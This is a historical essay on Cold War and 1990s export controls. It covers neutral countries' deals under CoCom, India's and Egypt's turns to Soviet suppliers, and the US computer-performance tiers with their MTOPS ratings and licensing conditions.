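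The two governments settled the wider question in June 1987 through an exchange of letters, which Finland could describe as less than an agreement. On exports of Finnish-made technology, the Finnish government promised only "information and consultations". It left the delicate work to the Confederation of Finnish Industries, whose staff checked applications for CoCom-controlled technology and promised to warn the American embassy early about possible sales. In return, Finland received 5(k) status, which Switzerland was the only other country outside CoCom to have. In November 1988 Swedish officials complained to Washington that their country was in a weaker position than Finland or Switzerland.

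### The Asian trading states

The National Academies' delegations found much less control in Asia when they visited in early 1986. Hong Kong was the exception, because as a British territory it followed CoCom's procedures. It sent London the applications for exports to China and the Soviet bloc, which rose from 239 in 1983 to 457 in 1985. Even so, its customs agency had only 14 full-time investigators.

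South Korea controlled only military exports, although its companies could already make memory chips and computers at or near the lower limit of CoCom's list. The delegation picked up hints that Korea might join CoCom, if only for the prestige of being recognised as a developed country. Malaysia had no security controls on the semiconductors that foreign companies assembled there.

Singapore controlled only munitions and explosives. Its officials described a certificate system for tracking goods through the port, but the delegation found that companies rarely applied for certificates and that the government did not require them to. The United States was pressing Singapore to sign a memorandum covering all CoCom-level technology, whatever its origin. During the delegation's visit, an article in the *Singapore Business Times* listed the objections to signing. Washington had offered no easier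 licensing in return, and the memorandum covered goods that Singapore was just beginning to produce and that buyers could find elsewhere. Singapore also lacked the staff and legal authority to monitor goods passing through its port, and signing would put it at a disadvantage against its competitors. The article added that India had obtained better terms.

### India's narrower promise

In a 1984 memorandum on technology transfer with the United States, India had agreed to control only technology of American origin. It accepted an obligation on re-exports of that technology but did not promise to withhold its own products from the Soviet Union, and it left goods from Europe or Japan to those suppliers' rules. A non-aligned government with close Soviet ties could defend these terms much more easily than the memorandum Singapore was resisting.

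India stood to gain an end to licensing delays. A business source told the National Academies delegation that licences for India had moved slowly while Washington waited for India to sign. By this account, the delays cost American exporters hundreds of millions of dollars and gave a Norwegian firm the chance to capture a large share of the Indian computer market and set up a joint venture with the Indian government. The estimate came from a single source with an interest in looser rules. But a Norwegian firm could plausibly have benefited, since most CoCom members were less strict than the United States about such sales.

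The memorandum may have removed one cause of delay, but how much it helped is uncertain. In early 1986 several American companies still said slow licensing had lost them sales in India and China, though some of those losses probably dated from before the memorandum. India also did not receive the treatment that Switzerland and Finland later obtained under section 5(k). A promise about re-exports could not settle concerns about India's own nuclear and rocket programs. When India sought a Cray supercomputer later in the decade, the two governments had to negotiate separate safeguards.

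### Administrative practice and alignment

These bargains clearly changed what officials did. Yugoslavia rewrote its certificates, Sweden inspected computer buyers, and Finland had industrialists screen export applications. There is much less evidence that the bargains changed which side a country favoured.

Rusk told Kennedy that Yugoslavia voted in the United Nations much as India and Indonesia did, and that its positions would probably remain close to the Soviet Union's while Tito was in power. Its economy had moved further towards the West, with only a quarter of its trade going to the Soviet bloc, and it took part in several Western economic organisations. Rusk gave American policy much of the credit, but he was defending that policy, and export licences were a small part of it. The United States also provided about $2 billion in economic and military aid between 1949 and 1961, and the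 Soviet boycott had left Yugoslavia with few alternatives to trading with the West.

Jensen-Eriksen argues that in some ways the Finns did choose a side, and his evidence of day-to-day cooperation with American officials is strong. But Finnish industrialists were already trying to bring their country closer to Western Europe, so the 1987 agreement probably suited their preferences more than it changed them. Finland's formal position hardly changed. In 1991 its Supreme Court cleared two businessmen of treason for selling Western high technology to the Soviet Union, ruling that Finland had never committed itself to CoCom's rules. They only had to pay fines for breaking Finnish export regulations.

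### The proposal for a wider community

The 1987 National Academies panel wanted to extend the exchange to many more countries. It proposed a "community of common controls", whose members would apply the same restrictions to sales to the Soviet bloc and remove most restrictions on trade with one another. The panel argued that the United States had little choice, because technology was spreading quickly and more countries could make advanced products without American help. The community would therefore eventually have to include industrialising states outside CoCom.

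The panel saw that a country might profit by staying outside the controls and selling to everyone. It proposed that members impose strict controls on exports to any such country. But it doubted that pressure alone would persuade many governments, especially neutral ones outside Europe, so it also recommended offering them a shorter control list, favourable licensing and the prospect of looser re-export controls.

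The panel's delegations heard many complaints about re-export controls. Companies in Asia objected that a $2 American chip could make a $20,000 machine subject to American licensing. European companies said they seldom received a licence within a month or two and often waited six months, partly because the Commerce Department sent some decisions across the Atlantic by surface mail. Many people also suspected that the controls were designed to help American firms, but the panel found no evidence that the United States had used CoCom's exceptions process for unfair commercial advantage.

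These interviews were off the record, and companies may have remembered their worst cases most clearly. One company interviewed in West Germany had counted 625 re-export requests from its European operations in 1985. Decisions took three to four weeks on average, although some took ten.

Even so, the National Academies delegations found companies in Britain, Austria, Sweden and elsewhere looking for alternatives to American parts. Swedish manufacturers wanted to design American components out of their products where they could, though they considered the American market too important to abandon. Each American part a company replaced made easier American licensing less valuable to it. One Korean company waited two to three months each time it imported essentially the same American laser technology, and eventually bought from a German supplier instead.

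## Turning to the other bloc as a supplier

Opponents of export controls often argue that countries unable to buy from the West will buy from its rival, then gradually align with that rival. The standard Cold War examples are India's choice of the Soviet MiG-21 fighter in 1962, the Soviet-built steel plant at Bokaro in eastern India, and Egypt's Aswan High Dam. Critics of current US policy make a similar prediction about Chinese AI chips.

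These examples involve different kinds of refusal. A government that refuses an export licence stops a sale between a buyer and a seller. A government that refuses to sell arms is often making a judgement about the buyer's conflicts with its neighbours. Withdrawing finance need not stop a sale, because the country can buy the same goods with money from elsewhere. Bokaro and Aswan were disputes about finance, and the MiG-21 case was about arms. None involved a refused licence for dual-use goods, so they are only indirect evidence about controls like CoCom's. The Viggen dispute of the 1970s, however, was over an American licence, and India then bought its aircraft from Britain.

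### India and the MiG-21

In the popular account, such as Rediff's *How India Got The MiG-21 63 Years Ago* (2025), Western governments refused India supersonic fighters or attached restrictive terms, and Moscow made a better offer. This is partly right. The United States supplied F-104 fighters to Pakistan in August 1961 and refused to sell India the air-to-air missiles that came with them. Kennedy (1962), in *Telegram From the White House to the Embassy in the United Kingdom*, ruled out F-104s for India because Pakistan might react by endangering American facilities at Peshawar. According to the US State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in India to the Department of State*, Kennedy's ambassador in Delhi, John Kenneth Galbraith, gave Prime Minister Nehru the more flattering explanation that the United States was not offering F-104s because it accepted India's non-alignment.

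But the Soviet Union was offering India aircraft before Pakistan received its F-104s. A Soviet trade official announced an offer of jets for rupees in January 1961, according to *Self Reliance and Self Sufficiency* (Tomar 1983), a study of the Indian aircraft industry. Indian engineers later went to the Soviet Union to look for an engine for the HF-24, a fighter India was developing. The Soviet engine was unsuitable, but they came back interested in the MiG-21. Since 1956 the Indian government had also wanted to build its military aircraft at home, so that no foreign supplier could ground them by withholding parts.

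The main Western alternative, the British Lightning, was a response to the Soviet offer. Kennedy asked the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, for "at least a spoiling offer", which he thought might buy time even if India was unlikely to accept it. In *Telegram From Prime Minister Macmillan to President Kennedy* (1962), Macmillan was willing to divert up to 24 new Lightnings from the Royal Air Force. They cost about £600,000 each, while NZPA-Reuter's *Planes for India* relayed an Indian newspaper report that the Soviet price was £262,500.

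Macmillan thought the Indians must care even more about how they paid than about price or quality. At £300,000 each, the 24 aircraft with their missiles and training equipment would still cost £12 million, and India could pay only in rupees, which Britain had no use for. The French would not sell their Mirage for rupees or on easy credit either, because other customers might demand the same. Macmillan suggested that Kennedy warn Nehru that India could lose American aid over the purchase. He thought this was the only thing that might "bring the Indians to heel". Galbraith did raise the likely reaction in Congress, but India signed an agreement with the Soviet Union on 29 August 1962.

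Tomar doubts that price was decisive, because the Western offer took account of India's shortage of foreign currency. Tomar gives more weight to India's wish to manufacture the aircraft. Nehru told Galbraith that Indian officers had found the MiG simpler and better suited to production in India than its Western rivals, and Tomar found no evidence that Britain had offered to let India build the Lightning. The United States refused to sell India F-104s, but India could still have bought another Western fighter and preferred the Soviet terms.

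### What India learned from building it

The 1962 agreement depended on India making its own jigs and tools, the equipment that holds and shapes aircraft parts, but India could not make them. In September 1964 the Soviet Union agreed to provide them, along with technical teams, 38 finished aircraft beyond the original 12, and loans of $142 million at 2 percent interest over ten years.

Hindustan Aeronautics Limited (HAL), the state aircraft company, delivered its first MiG-21, assembled from a Soviet kit, in January 1967, more than a year late. The first that Tomar counts as made in India followed in October 1970. Soviet officials would not hand over detailed design data, and the documents they did provide often came late. HAL expected those for a later model in March 1978 but received them in September 1979. The CIA's *India* (1983) reported that HAL was still importing components for the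 latest model and sending engines back to the Soviet Union for overhaul, more than 15 years after delivering its first MiG-21.

Indian decisions caused delays too. The government put the engine factory 1,500 kilometres by road from the airframe factory, although Soviet advisers had said a nearer site would save six to eight months. HAL was short of qualified staff, and for years its annual output was about a third to a half of the planned 30 aircraft. An Indian defence official told Tomar that a home-built MiG cost at least 15 to 20 percent more than an imported one.

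HAL learned to make many spare parts, but Tomar saw no benefit to its ability to design aircraft. Soviet secrecy probably contributed to that, though Western licences did not guarantee success either. HAL built a British transport aircraft, the HS-748, for more than it would have cost to import.

### Bokaro

In the early 1960s India had three government steel plants, built by British, West German and Soviet suppliers, and wanted American help with another at Bokaro. American surveyors estimated that the new plant would need $892 million in foreign finance by 1971. Time's *Foreign Aid* described the proposed loans as the largest American aid project yet. Kennedy supported them, but according to Time, a committee reviewing foreign aid objected to subsidising state-owned enterprises. The Indian government told its Parliament in 1963 that the US administration was sympathetic, though any commitment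 depended on Congress. Congress moved against the project in August 1963, and India withdrew its request.

Before the Soviet Union took on the Bokaro plant, India had planned to invite bids from around the world and seek credit from several countries, according to a minister quoted in the Indian Parliament's *Bokaro Steel Project* (1964). Under the terms given to the Indian Parliament (1965), Soviet organisations would prepare the detailed plans and supply the equipment that India could not make. An Indian organisation would help design some units inside the plant, and India would design and build everything outside it. This gave Indian engineers some part in the design, which they did not have with the MiG.

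The CIA had expected India to ask for Soviet help, but was less sure that Moscow would agree. According to the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities to Support Expansion of India's Steel Industry* (1963), the project would more than double Soviet aid to India, and Soviet industry was behind schedule with its own steel plants. The American plan called for two 170-ton oxygen converters, which make steel by blowing oxygen through molten iron, but the largest the Soviet Union had built held 100 tons. Soviet industry was weaker still in the mills that roll and finish steel. The CIA thought political advantage might outweigh these problems, and expected terms like those for earlier projects, with repayment over 12 years at 2.5 percent interest, in rupees or Indian goods.

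Soviet help at Bokaro changed who financed one steel plant, but in the early 1960s India still relied much more on American aid than on Soviet aid. Soviet aid commitments to India since 1955 totalled $811 million, while Time put American aid at $775 million in 1962 alone. The CIA still expected more than half of India's further steel expansion to 1971 to come from non-communist sources.

### The Aswan High Dam

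Egypt's dispute was also about money, but Egypt had begun to buy Soviet-bloc arms before the West withdrew its offer to help fund the Aswan High Dam. Time's *Egypt* put the cost of the dam at $1.5 billion and reported a Soviet offer to lend $300 million at 2 percent over 30 years. The West offered $200 million from the World Bank, plus American and British grants. The grants would help cover the foreign currency cost of the first phase, which *Memorandum by the Under Secretary of State (Hoover)* estimated at $31–42 million. The Western money came with economic conditions, and Dulles (1956), in *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Egypt*, wanted to rely on Egyptian assurances about keeping the economy stable and avoiding inflation.

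Some Egyptians wanted Western finance because it would balance Soviet military aid, according to the US State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Egypt to the Department of State*. But the embassy also reported that satisfaction with Soviet arms was weakening Egyptian reluctance to take Soviet money.

The United States withdrew its offer to help fund the Aswan Dam on 19 July 1956, and Britain followed. A week later, President Nasser nationalised the Suez Canal Company (Sorby 2016), and Egypt said canal revenues could pay for the dam. Moscow did not step in at once. JTA's *Nasser May Seek to Cover His Aswan Dam Failure by Attacking Israel* reported that month that diplomats in Moscow did not rule out Soviet help. Egypt and the Soviet Union signed *An Egyptian-Soviet Agreement about the Aswan Dam Construction* (1959) on 27 December 1958, almost two and a half years after the American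 withdrawal.

*From development aid to geopolitical leverage* (Third World Centre, 2026) presents the Western decision as an attempt to enforce alignment through aid. If that was the aim, it failed, but it is hard to say how much the decision alone changed Egypt's alignment. Israel, Britain and France attacked Egypt later in 1956, which must have damaged relations with the West more than the lost loan did. Building the dam did not give Moscow a permanent ally either. In 1972, two years after the dam was completed, Egypt expelled most of its Soviet military advisers.

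### Bargaining with both sides

Many non-aligned governments saw rival suppliers as a source of bargaining power. India's defence minister, Krishna Menon, said India would not choose its fighter to please either the Russians or the Americans (New Zealand Press Association, *Aircraft Deal*). *India's Ad Hoc Arsenal* (Smith, 1994) describes an effort to spread purchases so that no country or bloc could influence Indian policy by refusing equipment.

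The MiG agreement did not end Western supply. After China attacked India in October 1962, the United States and Britain gave India military equipment. According to Scroll.in, Kennedy was about to settle a $500 million military aid package when he was assassinated in November 1963. *The Indo-Soviet MIG Deal and Its International Repercussions* (Graham, 1964) describes how Western hostility to the purchase turned into tacit acceptance. In 1964 India discussed buying and assembling F-104s after all. Smith suspects the talks were mainly meant to worry Moscow, since India could hardly have paid for the aircraft.

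India also used approaches to Sweden and Japan to get British credit for frigates. Vayu Aerospace's *How the Baaz flew* recounts that the Soviet Union offered newer MiGs after India chose the Anglo-French Jaguar in the late 1970s. In 1983 the CIA thought that buying from the West helped India press Moscow for better weapons and terms. Some Indian MiGs carried Swedish, British and French equipment.

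This strategy worked less well when Western governments would not sell or India could not pay. The United States and Britain refused India three destroyers in the 1960s, and Britain was evasive about letting it build submarines. India bought Soviet submarines instead. This is a better example than the MiG of denial leading to a Soviet purchase, although Pakistan's acquisition of an American submarine had also given India a reason to buy. The Soviet boats, designed for colder seas, had recurring problems in tropical waters.

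### From supplier to alignment

Communist countries supplied about 10 percent of India's military imports in 1961 and 90 percent in 1971–1973. Denial contributed to this shift, because the United States stopped arms sales to both India and Pakistan during their 1965 war and kept restrictions for a decade. But India was also very short of foreign currency after severe droughts, and the Soviet Union accepted rupees and goods. When India's reserves more than doubled between 1976 and 1978, it bought the Anglo-French Jaguar strike aircraft and turned down the Soviet alternatives. The shortage of foreign currency therefore seems to explain much of India's earlier dependence on Moscow.

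India made its closest diplomatic commitment to the Soviet Union in the friendship treaty of August 1971. India and Pakistan were then approaching war over what became Bangladesh, and the United States was using Pakistan as its channel to China. The treaty did not follow a refused sale. India and the Soviet Union had both fallen out with China, and *The Main Drivers of Soviet Foreign Policy Towards India, 1955–1991* (2024) names the split with China, rivalry with the United States and communist ideology as the sources of Moscow's interest in India. The Soviet Union had also begun supporting India diplomatically before the MiG deal, when it used its UN Security Council veto to protect India after India seized Goa from Portugal in December 1961.

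The Soviet Union had other interests in the region, and in 1968 it agreed to supply arms to Pakistan, which was looking for a new source after the American embargo. Smith reports that the deliveries were small and that Pakistan had to promise not to use the weapons against India. Indians were dismayed anyway, and Pakistan kept its ties with China.

Arms purchases probably did more to preserve the Indian-Soviet relationship than to create it. *The Influence of Arms* (Lalwani, O'Donnell and colleagues, 2021) links these purchases to the durability of India's alignment with Russia. A fighter jet needs spare parts, overhauls and trained crews for decades, and India sometimes waited up to 37 months for Soviet spares. Changing suppliers would have meant replacing much of this support system. A dam or steel plant creates less of this dependence because its owner can run it with far less help from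 the builder.

Even so, India's heavy dependence on Soviet weapons did not give Moscow control over Indian policy. In 1968 India refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, to Moscow's disappointment, and criticised the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia. India ordered nearly $10 billion in arms between early 1980 and late 1983, 70 percent of it from the Soviet Union. Yet the CIA reported that India had repeatedly rejected Soviet requests for special access to its ports.

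## Computer performance limits and the first country tiers

American officials decided on the Viggen and on fighters for India case by case. For powerful computers, they gradually adopted a general rule that any machine above a set speed required a licence. Later they set different limits for different groups of countries, so an Indian university could need a licence for a machine that a Swiss university could buy without one.

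### The arrangement with Japan

Until the mid-1980s the United States controlled nearly all computer exports to communist countries. Mass production made small machines impossible to control, and in January 1985 the Commerce Department lifted controls on the IBM PC-XT and similar personal computers. Supercomputers were easier to control. Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, points out that they were large and few, and needed long-term support from the manufacturer, so hardly anyone could acquire and run one in secret.

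Japanese firms began to compete with American supercomputer makers in the early 1980s, and in 1984 the two governments agreed to control exports together. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study for the US government, describes how the arrangement worked. For seven years the two governments used a list of the ten or so fastest machines, adding any new computer that exceeded 100 MFLOPS (millions of floating-point operations per second, the arithmetic used in most scientific calculation). The United States published no rules, and Commerce Department officials settled the safeguards for each sale informally with the manufacturer. These could include round-the-clock surveillance, software that recorded what the computer was doing, and limits on who could use it. Manufacturers came to regard the decisions as arbitrary and complained that Japan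 was more lenient with its own firms.

Congress demanded a public definition of a supercomputer in 1988. Commerce first proposed 160 MFLOPS, the peak speed of the Cray-1, an early American supercomputer. In January 1990 it proposed three thresholds, at 100, 150 and 300 MFLOPS, with the strictness of safeguards depending mainly on the destination country. Neither proposal was final when the United States and Japan renegotiated their arrangement in 1991. They replaced the list of machines with a single limit of 195 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), a unit that CoCom had adopted the year before. Unlike MFLOPS, MTOPS also covered arithmetic other than floating-point and could rate small computers as well as large ones.

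Safeguards still depended on the buyer's country, with five levels by 1992. The United States and Japan applied no controls to each other, and close allies such as Britain and France faced minimal requirements. Buyers in Sweden and South Korea had to submit a safeguards plan. Buyers elsewhere also needed a certificate from their own government, and at the strictest level officials would normally refuse the licence. Sweden had helped to enforce American controls for four decades, but it ranked below NATO's larger members.

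The 195 MTOPS limit was soon out of date. When President Clinton visited Silicon Graphics in February 1993, an employee asked him to raise the limit because the company's workstations now exceeded it. That September his administration proposed 2,000 MTOPS. Negotiators agreed with Japan on 1,500, which the United States adopted in February 1994.

### Four tiers

Clinton announced a larger change in October 1995, which took effect in January 1996. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) placed every country in one of four tiers.

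| Tier | Main members | Licence needed above | Policy on applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Turkey, Japan, Canada, Mexico, Australia, New Zealand | No limit | None needed |
| 2 | Latin America, South Korea, Southeast Asian states such as Singapore and Malaysia, much of Africa, Poland, Hungary, the Czech and Slovak Republics, Slovenia | 10,000 MTOPS | Generally approve |
| 3 | India, Pakistan, China, the former Soviet Union, most of the Middle East and North Africa, the rest of Eastern Europe | 7,000 MTOPS for civilian users; 2,000 for military, nuclear, chemical, biological or missile users | Generally approve for civilians; case by case for the others |
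| 4 | Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan, Syria | 6 MTOPS for Sudan and Syria; any computer for the rest | Generally refuse |

The bureau chose the two main limits because it expected computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS to be widely available within two years and judged that machines of 10,000 MTOPS or more had many strategic uses.

The rules also covered re-exports. A foreign manufacturer needed American permission to send a computer of more than 7,000 MTOPS to tier 3 or 4 if it contained certain controlled American chips. Buyers almost anywhere in the world who used the new general licence for machines above 2,000 MTOPS could not let nationals of the seven tier 4 countries use them. Read literally, the rule required a Swedish university to keep its Iranian students off such a computer, even though Sweden was in tier 1.

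GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, lists the six criteria that officials used to assign countries to tiers:

- programs of national security concern, such as nuclear weapons or missiles;
- membership in non-proliferation and export control agreements;
- the strength of the country's own export controls and the risk of diversion;
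- overall relations with the United States;
- UN sanctions;
- past licensing decisions.

None of the criteria for assigning tiers concerned the university or company that wanted the computer. Austria, Finland, Ireland, Sweden and Switzerland joined the NATO allies in tier 1. South Korea was an American ally but went into tier 2, as did Brazil. India shared tier 3 with Pakistan, China and Russia. The United States had favoured Yugoslavia when it was a single country, but now put Slovenia in tier 2 and the other former Yugoslav republics in tier 3. The published rule listed Laos in both tier 2 and tier 3, presumably by mistake.

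### How officials rated a computer

Officials called a machine's rating its composite theoretical performance. *Category 4*, the computer chapter of the US export regulations as they stood in 2001, sets out the calculation in three steps.

The first step is to find the rate, R, of each processing unit. For floating-point arithmetic, this is the faster of its addition and multiplication rates, in millions of operations per second. If *t* is the time in microseconds that one operation takes:

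*R = the larger of 1/t(addition) and 1/t(multiplication)*

The second step adjusts for word length, the number of bits in each number that the unit handles. An operation on longer numbers does more work, so it counts for more. The result is the unit's theoretical performance, TP:

*TP = R × L, where L = 1/3 + (word length ÷ 96)*

For 64-bit numbers L is exactly 1, and for 32-bit numbers it is 2/3.

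The third step combines the units. The fastest counts in full and each of the others counts at a discount, C:

*CTP = TP₁ + C₂ × TP₂ + … + Cₙ × TPₙ*

If the units share memory, every C is 0.75. If they have separate memories and exchange data through channels, C starts at no more than 0.75 and falls to no more than 0.30 beyond the 256th unit, because large groups of processors spend more time waiting for one another.

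A personal computer with a 350-megahertz Intel Pentium II chip is a simple example. If the chip completes one floating-point operation per clock cycle and works on 80-bit numbers, R is 350 and L is 1/3 + 80/96, or 7/6. The rating is then 350 × 7/6 = 408.33 MTOPS, which is the figure GAO gave for such a machine in 1998. This was an ordinary desktop computer, but its rating was about twice the 1991 limit for a supercomputer.

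A shared-memory machine with seven of these processors would have rated 408.33 × (1 + 6 × 0.75), or about 2,246 MTOPS. Exporting it to a military laboratory in tier 3 would have required a licence.

### Faster chips and clusters

Goodman and colleagues proposed a method for choosing a limit. The lower bound was the most powerful computer that governments could not realistically control, or that countries of concern could build themselves. The upper bound was the least computing power that important military work still required. A limit below the lower bound would burden exporters without stopping anyone, and one above the upper bound would allow the military work that the controls were meant to prevent.

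In mid-1995 they put the lower bound at 4,000–5,000 MTOPS. They expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. They found one group of military research and development tasks starting at about 7,000 MTOPS and a group of military operational tasks at about 10,000. By their forecast, the new civilian limit for tier 3 would be unenforceable within about two years, and the tier 2 limit before 2000.

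One reason was that manufacturers of large computers had begun to use the same processors as ordinary workstations. These processors improved quickly because a huge commercial market paid for their development. Another was that buyers could expand many of the new machines themselves. A customer could buy a small version below the performance limit for a few hundred thousand dollars and later plug in more processors. One Cray model could accept them while it was running. Dealers sold thousands of comparable machines, so the manufacturer often did not know exactly what a customer had. Goodman and colleagues judged that governments lost effective control of a model about two years after its first sale.

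Clusters, which are groups of ordinary computers that share work over a network, were also a problem for the controls. Under a note in *Category 4*, officials did not add together the ratings of machines connected by a local network. Twenty-five of the Pentium computers had a combined theoretical performance of more than 10,000 MTOPS, but each was still rated at 408 for licensing. Adding the ratings together would hardly have helped, since anyone could buy the computers separately and the software to connect them was free. The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* came to include such clusters in its definition of a high performance computer.

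However, a cluster could not replace every supercomputer. Its network was typically ten to a hundred times worse than a large machine's internal connections, in both bandwidth and latency. According to Goodman and colleagues, clusters did well on work that divides into independent pieces, such as image analysis, but did not appear competitive in weather prediction, where processors constantly exchange results. A weather service in tier 3 would therefore have found it harder to work around the limits than many military users whose problems were easier to divide.

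The government raised the limits repeatedly. In August 1999 the Bureau of Export Administration (1999) raised the lower tier 3 limit from 2,000 to 6,500 MTOPS and moved Brazil, Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic into tier 1. These promotions fit the 1995 criteria, since Brazil had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty the year before and the other three had just joined NATO. They do not show that any of the four changed its policy to get better computers. In March 2000, *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (Bureau of Export Administration, 2000) raised the limits to 33,000 MTOPS for tier 2 and 20,000 for civilians in tier 3. That October, the Bureau of Export Administration (2000) raised them again, to 45,000 and 28,000, which meant the tier 2 limit had more than quadrupled in under five years. Clinton announced a final revision in January 2001, which merged tier 2 into tier 1.

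The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance, measured in weighted trillions of floating-point operations per second, after the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement had agreed on the change. The Code of Federal Regulations (2019) defines the new unit as counting only additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more. Total processing performance (TPP), the unit for today's AI chips, combines speed with bit length, as MTOPS did, and counts operations on much shorter numbers.

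### Lost sales and unmeasured risks

American manufacturers said that export controls were driving their customers to foreign rivals. Johnston quotes an estimate by the Council on Competitiveness, a pro-trade group, that the controls remaining after the 1993 changes cost American companies $640 million in sales and 12,240 jobs. A Sun Microsystems executive complained in 1993 of losing ground to Taiwanese and Korean manufacturers, which were outside CoCom.

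GAO's companion report, also titled *Export Controls* (1998), looked for foreign companies selling computers above 2,000 MTOPS to tier 3 and found few. American manufacturers could not name any sale there that they had lost to a foreign competitor. Only three Japanese companies competed with them worldwide. Two had sold nothing to tier 3, and the third did not provide usable figures. A German company had made a few sales, and a British one had never sold a machine outside the European Union. Japan, Germany and Britain also had export controls similar to the American ones.

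The tier 3 countries could not easily supply themselves either. China's machines ran at about 2,500 MTOPS, although China had announced one of 13,000 that US officials could not confirm. US officials put India's PARAM computers at about 2,000 but had not been allowed to test them. One official believed Russia had never built anything faster than 2,000. All three countries built few machines, and their quality was lower than that of machines from the United States, Japan or Europe.

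The manufacturers had good reason to report lost sales to GAO's auditors, so their failure to name any is strong evidence against the claim that they were losing sales to foreign rivals. They could still have lost money because of the controls, since GAO's count left out customers who gave up, bought a smaller machine or built one domestically. GAO also looked mostly at sales made after the rules were loosened in 1996, while the $640 million estimate concerned the earlier, stricter rules. That estimate came from a group campaigning for looser controls, and such losses are hard to measure. The industry probably did lose some sales, but few of them seem to have gone to foreign competitors in tier 3.

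The Commerce Department objected that foreign availability was a "Cold War concept" and that controls should depend on how widely computers had spread, whoever made them. GAO asked for evidence and received only the Stanford study. In its other report, GAO criticised that study for calling computers uncontrollable without calculating what control would cost. The study's estimates of how many machines would be too many to track ranged from about 200 to several thousand. Auditors found no evidence that any country of concern had secretly expanded an American computer beyond its limit.

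The two sides were partly answering different questions. Goodman and his colleagues asked whether a determined buyer could get an American machine without permission, and GAO asked whether a buyer could get a comparable machine from someone else. A buyer could sometimes get an American machine without permission when no one else sold a comparable one, and this situation was bad for honest civilian buyers. A weapons laboratory might accept a second-hand computer with no warranty and no contact with the manufacturer, but a university or weather service needed spare parts, training and repairs, and could not risk its reputation with American suppliers.

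Two sales to Russia showed that a weapons laboratory could obtain powerful computers despite export controls. Johnston describes how Silicon Graphics sold computers of about 4,500 MTOPS, without a licence, to the nuclear weapons laboratory at Chelyabinsk-70. The company said Russian officials had told it the computers were for environmental science, but the laboratory's website described its work on nuclear explosives. In the other case, an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 export violations in July 1998 and paid a fine of $8.5 million.

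Officials knew little about what such buyers could achieve. The Stanford team was supposed to assess how countries of concern might use powerful computers, but it described only American military uses because the government had not collected the necessary data on other countries. The executive branch changed the limits anyway, without doing its own threat assessment. The Defense Department replied that it had "considered" the risks in 1995, but GAO found no documents showing how it had done so.

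The exception was nuclear weapons. In June 1998 the Energy Department concluded that faster computers would help China's program most, especially if a treaty stopped all nuclear tests. A country just starting a nuclear program could design only simple weapons, and a personal computer was enough for those. The department thought India and Pakistan could now make better use of machines of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, because their tests of May 1998 had given them data for simulations. Civilians in India could buy computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence, so the limit could have done little to keep these machines from a weapons program that obtained them through a civilian buyer.

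A follow-up Stanford study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), re-examined whether any sensible limit was left. It found that computers were still improving rapidly, but suggested that officials rate each machine at the largest size to which a buyer could expand it. By GAO's account, this would have brought expandable computers back under export control. It would also have required more licences for civilian buyers who never intended to expand their machines.

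### What a tier meant for a university or weather service

Most civilian buyers noticed little difference between the tiers at first, because most computers were below every civilian limit. Between January 1996 and September 1997, American companies exported 3,967 machines of more than 2,000 MTOPS, and 92 percent of them were rated below 7,000. India received 19, none of which needed an individual licence. The Commerce Department approved 395 computer licences in the 1995 fiscal year and 42 in 1997.

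A university in tier 3 still had to convince the seller that it was civilian. The 1996 rules left this judgement to exporters, who risked prosecution if they were wrong. A state university with a physics department and a defence ministry contract might be hard to classify, so a cautious company could decline the sale. After the Russian cases, Congress required exporters, from February 1998, to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to tier 3 and to give officials ten days to object. Commerce also had to check every such machine after delivery. Neither requirement applied to sales to tier 2.

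The university needed a licence for a computer above the limit. Officials would "generally" approve it for any buyer in tier 2 and for civilian buyers in tier 3, but they could attach conditions. According to GAO, the government might require additional safeguards for computers above 20,000 MTOPS in tier 2 and 10,000 in tier 3. The Bureau of Export Administration published 36 possible conditions and chose among them for each sale.

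Several conditions would have affected teaching and research directly. A university could have to set up a committee with an expert from each department to review every request to use the computer, and to report each month on jobs that ran beyond their agreed size. Security staff would read the usage logs every day. The staff and the manufacturer's representatives had to certify that a program served an approved purpose before it could use the machine's full resources, and they had to approve any later change to it. Researchers change their programs constantly, so this condition alone could have made the computer much less useful. The conditions normally forbade terminals outside the building, and an independent consultant might audit the centre every three months at the university's expense.

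Banks, insurers and airline reservation systems usually qualified for fewer safeguards. The government apparently worried less about a business that ran the same programs every day than about a university where hundreds of people wrote their own.

A weather service was closer to the bank in this respect, since it ran a small number of established programs. But it depended on outside observations, and under the strictest conditions it needed permission to connect the computer to any other network and had to pass incoming data through a separate processor first. The government also had a reason to be suspicious of it, because Goodman and colleagues listed weather forecasting precise enough for military operations among the tasks that began at about 10,000 MTOPS, the tier 2 limit. A civilian forecaster who wanted a better model would have applied for the same kind of machine. India's weather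 service had already accepted safeguards that kept other Indian scientists from using its Cray.

The conditions were probably less strict in practice than on paper. Commerce officials told GAO that they no longer reviewed computer logs, had never made a short-notice visit and did not monitor machines remotely. They left the safeguards to the exporter. When officials visited, they checked that the computer was still there, but not how it was being used. The safeguards therefore mainly burdened buyers who took them seriously, and a dishonest buyer had a fair chance of escaping notice.

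Very large machines went mostly to tier 1. By September 1997, American companies had exported 50 computers of more than 13,000 MTOPS to tier 1, five to tier 2 and one to tier 3. These machines made up 1.7 percent of the powerful computers that tier 1 bought, and about half of one percent of those that each of the other two tiers bought. Licensing may have contributed to the difference, but so may smaller research budgets in tiers 2 and 3. Tier 3 faced much stricter rules than tier 2, yet very large machines made up about the same share of its purchases. This suggests that budgets explain the difference better than licensing does, although six computers are too few to settle the matter.

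## India's supercomputers, bought and built

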